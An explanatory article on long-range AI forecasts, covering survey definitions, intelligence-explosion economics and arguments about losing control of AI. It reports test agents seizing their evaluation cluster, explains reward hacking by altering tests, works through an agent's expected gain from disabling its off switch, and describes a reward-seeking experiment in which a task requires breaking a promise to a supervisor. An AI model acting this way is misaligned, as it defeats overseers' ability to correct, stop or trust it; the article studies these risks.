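# Long-range forecasts of how advanced autonomous AI will affect humanity, and how experts, governments and religious bodies assess them

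## What exactly is being forecast?

Long-range forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when it will reach some level of ability and what will happen to people when it does. AI researchers, company leaders, economists and professional forecasters make them. The predicted dates range from next year into the next century, and the predicted consequences range from ordinary productivity gains to human extinction. Most of the dispute concerns autonomous AI systems, or agents, which pursue a task over many steps with little human direction.

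Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on machine learning, made one of the best-known of these forecasts in December 2024. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%, as the French-language news site La Nouvelle Tribune reported in *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026). The forecast includes an effect on people (extinction), a period (to the end of 2054) and a probability, but no description of the AI, such as how capable it would have to be to cause extinction. A stated capability threshold would give others something to watch for before the thirty years are up.

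Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, defined AI takeover more explicitly in a November 2026 lecture in Toronto. He described it as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth, and in which a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the definition at length. The definition does not include human deaths, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

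Christiano gave several probabilities that autumn, and they can look inconsistent because they are for different outcomes. La Nouvelle Tribune reported the earliest. The later ones come from Patel's (2026) interview, *Paul Christiano*; Constantin's (2026) news report, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*; and the lectures, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

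| Event | Period | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic loss of control | Three years from September 2026 | 15% | La Nouvelle Tribune |
| A superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government exists, if nobody slows development | One year from November 2026 | 1 in 3 | Patel |
| AI takes over | 2027 | About 10% | Constantin |
| AI takes over, if developers build as fast as they can | Not given | About 1 in 2 | Christiano and Wiblin |

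The one-in-three figure is the chance that AI will be able to overthrow the government, not that it will do so. Dividing the 10% chance of takeover by this figure suggests that takeover follows in about three cases out of ten once such an AI exists. This calculation is valid only if both figures assume the same pace of development, and the one-in-three figure explicitly assumes that nobody slows down.

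### The level of ability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation. They point out that the wording leaves open which tasks count and how many make "most". They also list rival definitions that would give quite different dates. One research team scores AI on ten domains of human cognition, using adapted psychological tests, and put OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 at 57% of the way to AGI. "Transformative AI" means AI that brings about an economic or social change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, regardless of how it performs on tests.

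An AI could meet the economic definition of AGI without being able to set and pursue its own goals. So a forecast date for economic AGI is, on its own, fairly weak evidence about loss of control, the state in which people can no longer correct, limit or stop AI systems.

Surveys of researchers use a stricter term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 and told them that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. But Sarma and colleagues use the same term for an older and much easier standard, under which machines need only carry out most professions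 as well as a typical human.

Grace and colleagues also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, which they called full automation of labour. An occupation counts as fully automatable once machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The same exception for jury service and the same instruction about feasibility apply.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental work. People often use the word loosely. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes it as AI that can do approximately everything better than you. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers narrower targets, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists once a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. A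 "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

The choice of target can shift a forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. This gap is strange because a job is more or less a bundle of tasks. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should already be able to do every job, or be very close to it. Yet Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys too.

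They do not know why, and they offer several guesses:

- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- The questions on labour first took respondents through four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) and had them name an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Thinking through concrete cases may have pushed the dates back.
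- Some respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Some may have answered about adoption despite the instruction.

Much of the gap between 2047 and 2116 probably comes from differences between the questions rather than from beliefs about technology. A newspaper could report either date from this survey as what AI researchers expect. The gap is much smaller at the early end, where the same forecasts give a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037.

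### Ability, use and social change

Even with a fixed definition, a forecast date can refer to different moments. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people put it to work in widely used products; and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs, security or international politics. Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, and economists mostly forecast its effects. A computer scientist could therefore predict "AGI by 2030" while an economist predicts "no major impact on labour until 2045", and both could be right.

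Electricity is the standard example of a long delay. In US manufacturing, productivity gains across the whole sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But the factory figure measures economic results and the ChatGPT figure measures uptake, so ChatGPT's growth shows that software can spread very fast, not that workplaces reorganise around it equally fast. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment, which electricity could not do.

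Even specialists can easily confuse the stages. Both survey targets above concern feasibility, so they belong to the stage at which a capability exists. But Sarma and colleagues describe the 2116 date as also requiring economic deployment, a reading that Grace and colleagues told their respondents to set aside.

The order of the stages gives little protection against some dangers, because an AI can do damage before anyone sells it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation, in an episode that Christiano and Wiblin call the Hugging Face hack. Forecasters who worry about loss of control therefore track other moments. thezvi lists several, including when humans are effectively out of the loop in AI research, the "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover, and the death of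 everyone. These could happen years apart or almost at the same time. Vague language makes them hard to tell apart. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" complained that some people say humanity is "no longer in control" when they mean extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence.

### Reading the numbers

A median year is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening. A median of 2047 for HLMI means that HLMI is as likely to arrive by the end of 2047 as after it, not that 2047 is the expected year.

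For a group, the median also depends on how someone combines the answers. Grace and colleagues had each respondent give three pairs of years and probabilities, then fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's answers. If *Fᵢ*(*t*) is the probability that respondent *i* gives to arrival by year *t*, the group's curve is the plain average over all *N* respondents:

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *N*, with *n* = *N*

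The group's median is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 0.5, which may differ from the middle respondent's answer. The method cannot represent the answer "never", because a gamma curve always climbs towards 100%.

The spread shows how sure the forecaster is. A forecast that gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 is very uncertain. In a group forecast, the spread combines each person's uncertainty with disagreement between people. An average of 10% could mean that everyone says 10%, or that a fifth say 50% and the rest say zero. Disagreement is often large. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 expert panel on whether AI would, by 2040, solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

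A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If companies do slow down and no such AI appears in 2027, the forecast will not have been tested. Calculating an overall risk from a conditional forecast also requires the probability of the condition and the risk if it isn't met. For example, Christiano likens the risk of takeover under full-speed development to a coin flip, or 50%. If full-speed development has a 40% chance of happening and takeover risk is 10% otherwise (both numbers are invented), the overall risk is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%.

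A subjective probability expresses a person's degree of belief and does not require a record of similar cases. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", and in the same answer that "nobody knows how to estimate it". NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports both remarks. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objects that Hinton's figure rests on neither science nor research. Hinton replied that he is not really predicting anything, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an interview summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He wants to convey that something extremely serious could happen, and he compares the situation to getting into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would do.

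Huang is right that no calculation produced the number. That is a reason to distrust its precision, but it doesn't support a lower number.

Subjective probabilities also need their time limits attached. Hinton's "10%" of 2026 sounds like the bottom of his 2024 range, but it covers ten years and not thirty. If the risk is the same every year, a yearly risk *h* adds up over *n* years to a total of

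*p* = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

On that assumption, 10 to 20% over thirty years is a yearly risk of about 0.35 to 0.74%, and 10% over ten years is about 1.05%. The newer statement therefore implies a yearly risk about 1.4 to 3 times as high. This fits the change in Hinton's estimate of the window for such a disaster. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he used to put it at thirty to fifty years, then at ten to twenty, and now at perhaps ten or less. This arithmetic deserves only limited weight, since in October he was again speaking of 10 to 20% over the coming decades.

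### What AI can do in December 2026

AI agents now finish long software tasks on their own, and the length of task they can manage is growing fast. Sarma and colleagues note that in December 2025 the evaluation nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time at tasks that take skilled people nearly five hours. In METR's earlier measurements that length doubled every four months, a pace that would take it past a full working day during 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements in November 2026 with much longer tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Everyday research work is harder for the agents. According to internal figures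 in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as evidence that benchmarks overstate what AI does in real workplaces. Models are also weaker at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR had them design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful.

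In mathematics, AI has solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations. On 20 November 2026 Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Since September, mathematicians and companies had already solved hundreds of other long-standing problems with AI, as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) recounts. The researchers who answered the 2023 survey had estimated a 50% chance that AI would solve a problem of this rank within 27 years. Nobody yet knows how far the ability extends beyond mathematics and code. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's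 most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

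## Why do some researchers expect AI to transform human life within decades?

AI research consists largely of mathematics and code, so an AI that is very good at both might be able to improve AI itself, even if it cannot plan a wedding. Most researchers who expect AI to transform human life within decades start from this possibility. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI keeps getting more capable as developers use more computing power and better algorithms.
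2. AI takes over most or all of the work of AI research.
3. AI research then speeds up, possibly faster and faster.
4. Cheap machine labour changes the economy and the rest of science.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out a recent version of this argument. The 22 authors include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio (another pioneer of machine learning), and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two companies that are trying to automate AI research. The authors think AI is on track to do most of this research within a few years. An intelligence explosion might follow, in which AI improves AI faster and faster and years of progress happen in months.

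A forecast of change within decades doesn't depend on all four premises. Even if research never accelerates, twenty more years of progress at today's pace could transform the economy. A forecast of upheaval within two or three years is much harder to defend without that acceleration.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published the core idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

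Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to the word "unquestionably". Good's early steps are hard to fault, because the machine is by definition a better designer than the people who built it. But the machine it designs may be only slightly better. If the first redesign brings a 10% improvement, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, every machine improves on the last, but performance levels off about 21% above that of the first machine. Good's premises allow this outcome as well as an explosion.

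Modern versions of Good's argument replace "unquestionably" with a condition that researchers can try to measure. They also require only AI that is good at AI research, whereas Good's version required a machine that could outdo people at every intellectual task.

### Computing power and algorithms

Developers can improve AI by using more computing power, or by finding algorithms and data that get more out of the same power. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of both. Training compute, the computing power used to build a model, has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so a developer can reach the same ability a year later with about a third of the compute. Multiplying the two rates shows that "effective compute" grows roughly 12- to 15-fold a year.

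AI models have reliably become more capable as training compute has increased. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, models have gained about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. This is good evidence for the first premise, but it also means that steady progress requires exponential growth in compute. Spending on chips and power cannot grow fivefold a year for decades. Chan and colleagues also expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present pace after 2028. Developers already partly avoid this problem by training models on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

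The efficiency figure is less certain than the compute figure, with published estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole training process. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of the gain may come from better data, and much of it from a few innovations that help mainly at large scale. If so, software would improve more slowly once compute stopped growing. The premise seems likely to hold for the next few years, but over several decades it probably depends on AI finding the improvements itself.

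### AI as the researcher

AI research is unusually easy to automate because nearly all of it happens on computers, many results come with a clear score, and the companies have detailed data on how their staff work. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did with only broad human oversight rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In May, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. However, models still fail some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish.

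Leading AI companies currently employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that full automation would provide the equivalent of 20 million working full-time. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) a day, and models have produced about 500,000 tokens each on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the estimate, which would range from 2 million to 200 million if the second number is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

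This calculation assumes that an expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. The research organisation Forethought points out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that it might cost far more at first. If an AI needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of a few thousand people. The huge workforce would then arrive only after running costs fell, though they have been falling fast.

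### The feedback loop

Whether such a workforce would set off an explosion depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In Forethought's example, an AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AIs.

If each further doubling in efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last (6, then 18), the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows down. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and in theory progress becomes infinite after eight months. Progress speeds up only if this factor is below two, because each doubling in efficiency also doubles the number of AIs at work.

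Economists who study innovation use a more general equation. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *R* the research effort. The growth rate of *A* is

*g* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed, and a lower value means that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the software improves.

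While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software means more researchers on the same chips, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *R* gives

*g* = constant × *A*^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as *A* rises if the ratio *r* = λ/β exceeds 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, this factor is 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93. With the same λ and β = 0.7, it is 2^(0.1), or about 1.07.

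These two cases differ less than the names "explosion" and "fizzle" suggest. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take about 3.7 years in the accelerating case and about 7 years in the slowing one. During the first couple of years, people would find it hard to tell which case they were in. The gap becomes enormous later, because the accelerating curve mathematically reaches infinity after about 7.5 years.

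Progress that eventually fizzles out can still be fast at first. Forethought works through a case with *r* = 0.7 in which the first doubling after full automation takes one month and software improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Forethought reports Epoch AI's central estimates: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. Forethought considers the computer vision estimate, which ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, the most relevant of these to modern AI.

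*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) is the source of the figures that Chan and colleagues use. Its central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third, which is entirely above 1, rules out a fizzle.

Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The value of λ is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, and economists normally assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is set to 1 and the ratio of λ to β is kept the same, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months instead of 17. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace and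 leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of researchers.

The data behind these figures are weak. Ho and Whitfill estimated research effort from the number of people who had published papers in a field, which is a rough measure of work done. Computing power also grew throughout the period and may account for some of the apparent gains from research, in which case the true *r* would be lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would make *r* higher.

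Computing power is probably the most serious complication, because researchers need it for experiments. When Ho and Whitfill include it as an input in their analysis of data from AI companies, the estimated returns to research fall by about a factor of three, to below 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four companies to test whether extra researchers can make up for scarce chips, but their results were inconclusive. Nobody has shown that chips are not a constraint, but if they aren't, the central estimates lean towards acceleration.

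Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do part of the work. They calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain from using AI over a period in which the company's models improved by about 16 points, which is about 9% per point, compounded. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But the 9% is an average over a period that began with AI giving little or no help, so the latest points may have raised productivity more than the early ones.

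### How far and how fast

No real process reaches infinity, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows what would have to happen for AI progress even to head towards it. AI improves in steps: researchers find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Infinite growth in a finite time requires infinitely many steps, so the steps would have to keep getting shorter without limit. At present, a large training run alone can take three months or more.

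If each step takes a fixed amount of time, AI could still improve faster than exponentially, but its progress would never become a vertical line on the graph. Ord also notes that the usual equation describes a growing number of AI researchers and leaves out any gain from each one becoming more intelligent. The equation may therefore understate the speed of progress.

A very large workforce may also be hard to use. The equation implies that enough researchers could produce any speed of progress. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, because some steps have to wait for others. For example, no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but doubts that past growth rates can predict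 when it will happen.

Hardware could keep progress accelerating even if software could not. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds of about 50% that improvements in software would be enough on their own, 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for growth in chip production. Hardware is slower, since new chips and factories usually take years. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that a software explosion would have a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same time. These estimates are judgements informed by models, and the ratio *r* is uncertain enough that other researchers could reasonably choose quite different numbers.

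### Machine labour and economic growth

Faster-improving AI would transform most people's lives only if it changed the economy. In ordinary growth models, output depends on capital (machines and buildings) and labour. In a common version, doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only about 26%, because there are too few people to use the new machines. If machines can do all the work, doubling their number doubles output, including the production of new machines.

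The growth rate of such an economy is roughly

growth = *s* × *a* − *d*

where *s* is the share of output that people invest, *a* is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines, and *d* is the share of machines that wear out each year. Take *s* = 25% and *d* = 5% (both invented). If a dollar's worth of machines produces 33 cents a year, the economy grows by about 3%, close to the world's recent rate. At one dollar a year it grows by 20%, and at two dollars by 45%. Very fast growth therefore requires machines that are cheap compared with what they produce, as well as able to replace people.

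Trammell and Korinek review such models in *Economic growth under transformative AI* and conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even without automated research. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it on its own. Economists often call growth "explosive" when world output rises by 30% a year or more. Naudé, an economist at RWTH Aachen University, uses the same threshold and concludes that such growth is not imminent.

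Automated research could restore a feedback loop between population and technology. As Ord recounts, the economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years the human population grew faster as it got larger. More people had more ideas, which improved technology and allowed the population to grow further. The loop weakened once richer families began to have fewer children. AI could strengthen it again because a company can turn its profits directly into more AI workers.

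*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two mechanisms. Better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation with full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years. This date is better read as the point where the model breaks down than as a forecast.

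All of these models depend most on the assumption that machines can replace people almost completely, or that automation advances quickly enough that the tasks still needing people don't become a bottleneck. They also depend on there being enough energy, land and minerals, and on the public letting companies build. Cunningham and colleagues note that at least 20 US data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. They also distinguish AI's progress at improving algorithms from its progress at economically useful work in general, and the first could accelerate without the second.

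Fast growth would not necessarily raise wages. Trammell and Korinek expect labour's share of income to collapse, so total wages could rise or fall. For example, if output grows tenfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 3%, total wages halve. If the share falls only to 12%, they double. In both cases, most of the new income goes to whoever owns the machines.

### Medicine, wealth and longer lives

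Many people who warn about an intelligence explosion also expect large benefits from advanced AI. Good began the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Chan and colleagues think an explosion could bring medical cures, and possibly new technologies such as atom-by-atom manufacturing, years or decades sooner.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made one of the fullest cases for this view in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He argues that a small number of discoveries drive much of this progress, and that more scientific talent would have produced many of them sooner. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a gene-editing tool.

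On this view, AI could help people prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, reduce cancer deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. For poorer countries, Amodei describes a dream scenario of 20% annual economic growth, which would make an economy about six times as large in a decade.

Experiments and clinical trials take time however clever the researcher is, so Amodei expects AI to speed up research roughly tenfold rather than produce results instantly. He also argues that trials are slow partly because most new drugs work only slightly, and that a drug with a large effect can be tested quickly, as the COVID-19 vaccines were. This seems right for infections and some cancers, but less convincing for slow diseases such as Alzheimer's, where even an excellent preventive drug would take years to show an effect.

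The prediction about lifespan is the weakest of these. Amodei points out that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, so another doubling would continue the trend. But much of that increase came from preventing deaths in childhood, and rich countries have few such deaths left to prevent. Reaching 150 would require slowing ageing, and it would take many decades to confirm that a treatment had achieved this.

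Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), is mostly about the dangers of the same systems, whose benefits depend on people staying in control of them.

### The weakest premise

The estimates for acceleration are the most uncertain, but the last premise is the weakest, because the argument depends on it and the evidence for it is mostly theoretical. AI has proved itself in mathematics and coding, where computers can check the answers. The growth forecasts depend on AI replacing people in nearly all work, including physical work, and the medical forecasts depend on it speeding up laboratory work and trials as well as the search for ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected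 AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

This weakness affects the date more than the outcome. If AI able to do most jobs arrived in 2030 and took two to four decades to raise productivity, as electric power did, it would transform the economy between 2050 and 2070, still within decades.

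## Why might people lose control of highly capable AI?

Researchers describe two main ways people might lose control of advanced AI. Misaligned AI systems might pursue goals their makers did not intend, and resist correction. Or people might hand over work, decisions and influence to AI step by step until they are no longer in control, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats both as separate from misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm.

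Better training could prevent misalignment, but it might do little about gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks.

### How training can produce the wrong goal

Modern AI models acquire goals through training rather than having developers write them in. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A "goal" here means whatever outcome the model's behaviour reliably brings about in different situations, so the argument does not require AI to be conscious or feel desire.

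The grader sometimes rewards the wrong behavior. If it judges a programming task by whether the software passes the tests, a model can earn as high a score by altering the tests as by fixing the software. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Even when an AI's training is graded accurately, the grades can fail to determine which goal it learns. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to run right. When researchers moved the coin, the AI ran past it. Collecting the coin and running right had earned the same score in training, so the researchers could not have used the scores to tell which goal the AI had learned.

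Developers can fix that case by moving the coin around during training. This kind of fix may fail if the model's goal is to satisfy the grader, a goal that Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. Such a model will score well on every new example developers add if it correctly predicts what the grader will reward.

### Why different goals favour the same steps

A wrong goal would matter much more if the AI didn't always let people correct it. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently capable AI might resist correction. Even a robot built only to play chess would have reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire more computing power, since both would help it win more games.

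The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name instrumental convergence. AIs with very different final goals would benefit from the same intermediate steps: staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more capable and gaining resources. Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a more intelligent AI would not automatically adopt human values.

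A small calculation shows how this works for shutdown. Suppose an agent gets *V* points for finishing a task and has a probability *p* of finishing if it keeps running. If there is a probability *q* that its operators will switch it off first, disabling the switch raises its expected score by

gain = *q* × *p* × *V*

With invented values of *V* = 100, *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, the expected score rises from 81 to 90. The gain is the same whether the task is curing a disease or making paperclips.

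Developers could penalise the agent for touching the switch, but the penalty must exceed 90 points to deter an agent that has a one-in-ten chance of being caught. They could instead award points for being switched off, but then the agent might try to provoke a shutdown. Nate Soares and colleagues described this difficulty in *Corrigibility* (2015), and nobody has found a fully satisfactory solution.

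Instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would share reasons to avoid shutdown, applies to agents that choose actions by their effect on a lasting goal. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in a broad class of simplified environments, the best strategy for most goals keeps options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. But trained models do not follow perfect strategies, and a model that aims only to finish its present task within its instructions has much less to gain from avoiding shutdown. Instrumental convergence is a good reason to expect some pressure towards resisting correction, but it is a weak basis for predicting what a particular model will do.

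### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make the strongest version of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument has four main steps:

1. Developers grow AI models through training and cannot read a model's goals from the billions of numbers inside it.
2. The resulting goals will differ from the intended ones in strange ways. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, for example, and humans invented contraception.
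3. A superintelligence with such goals would take the resources it could use, and people would be in its way.
4. Humanity gets only one attempt, because a failure with an AI powerful enough to win leaves nobody to try again.

They conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt.

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, object that the argument is speculative. They wrote that no existing AI design could improve itself autonomously, and that people's inability to understand a model is not evidence that the model has a strategy. The first point is weaker now that AI does a substantial share of Anthropic's research and development. The second still has force. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI could endanger people through indifference, without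 being hostile, because few of the goals it might have would require living people.

Other critics attack the comparison with evolution. In a review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately train for the behaviour they want in many environments and check the results. The reply is that developers can mostly check only behaviour, and a reward-seeking model would pass those checks. This makes the outcome of training uncertain, but it doesn't show that training will usually fail.

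Clara Collier, reviewing the book for *Asterisk* magazine, argued that the "one attempt" step depends on AI becoming vastly more capable very suddenly. With slower progress, people could learn from the failures of weaker systems. Defenders of the book answer that however gradual the progress, some system will be the first that could win, and developers can't fully test the safeguards against it on earlier systems. That seems right, but gradual progress would still help a great deal, since developers would face that system with better methods and more warnings.

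An AI might also take over and leave people alive, because sparing them would take so few of its resources. Yudkowsky argued in a 2024 essay that it would still need a reason to spare them. He noted that Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and that the same share of a $170 billion fortune is about $77. A billionaire could easily afford to give a stranger $77 but usually doesn't. However, an AI trained on human writing and human approval might well place some small value on people, so extinction is less certain than takeover.

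The book's conclusion is nearly certain only if each of its four steps is nearly certain. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the conclusion at 0.8⁴, or about 41%, which is far below the book's estimate but still extremely alarming.

### An experiment on reward-seeking

A model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as a model that seeks high scores, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader.

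Researchers took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders demand honesty. They trained a second copy of each on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leaders demand that the task be finished at all costs. They then gave every copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using that tool.

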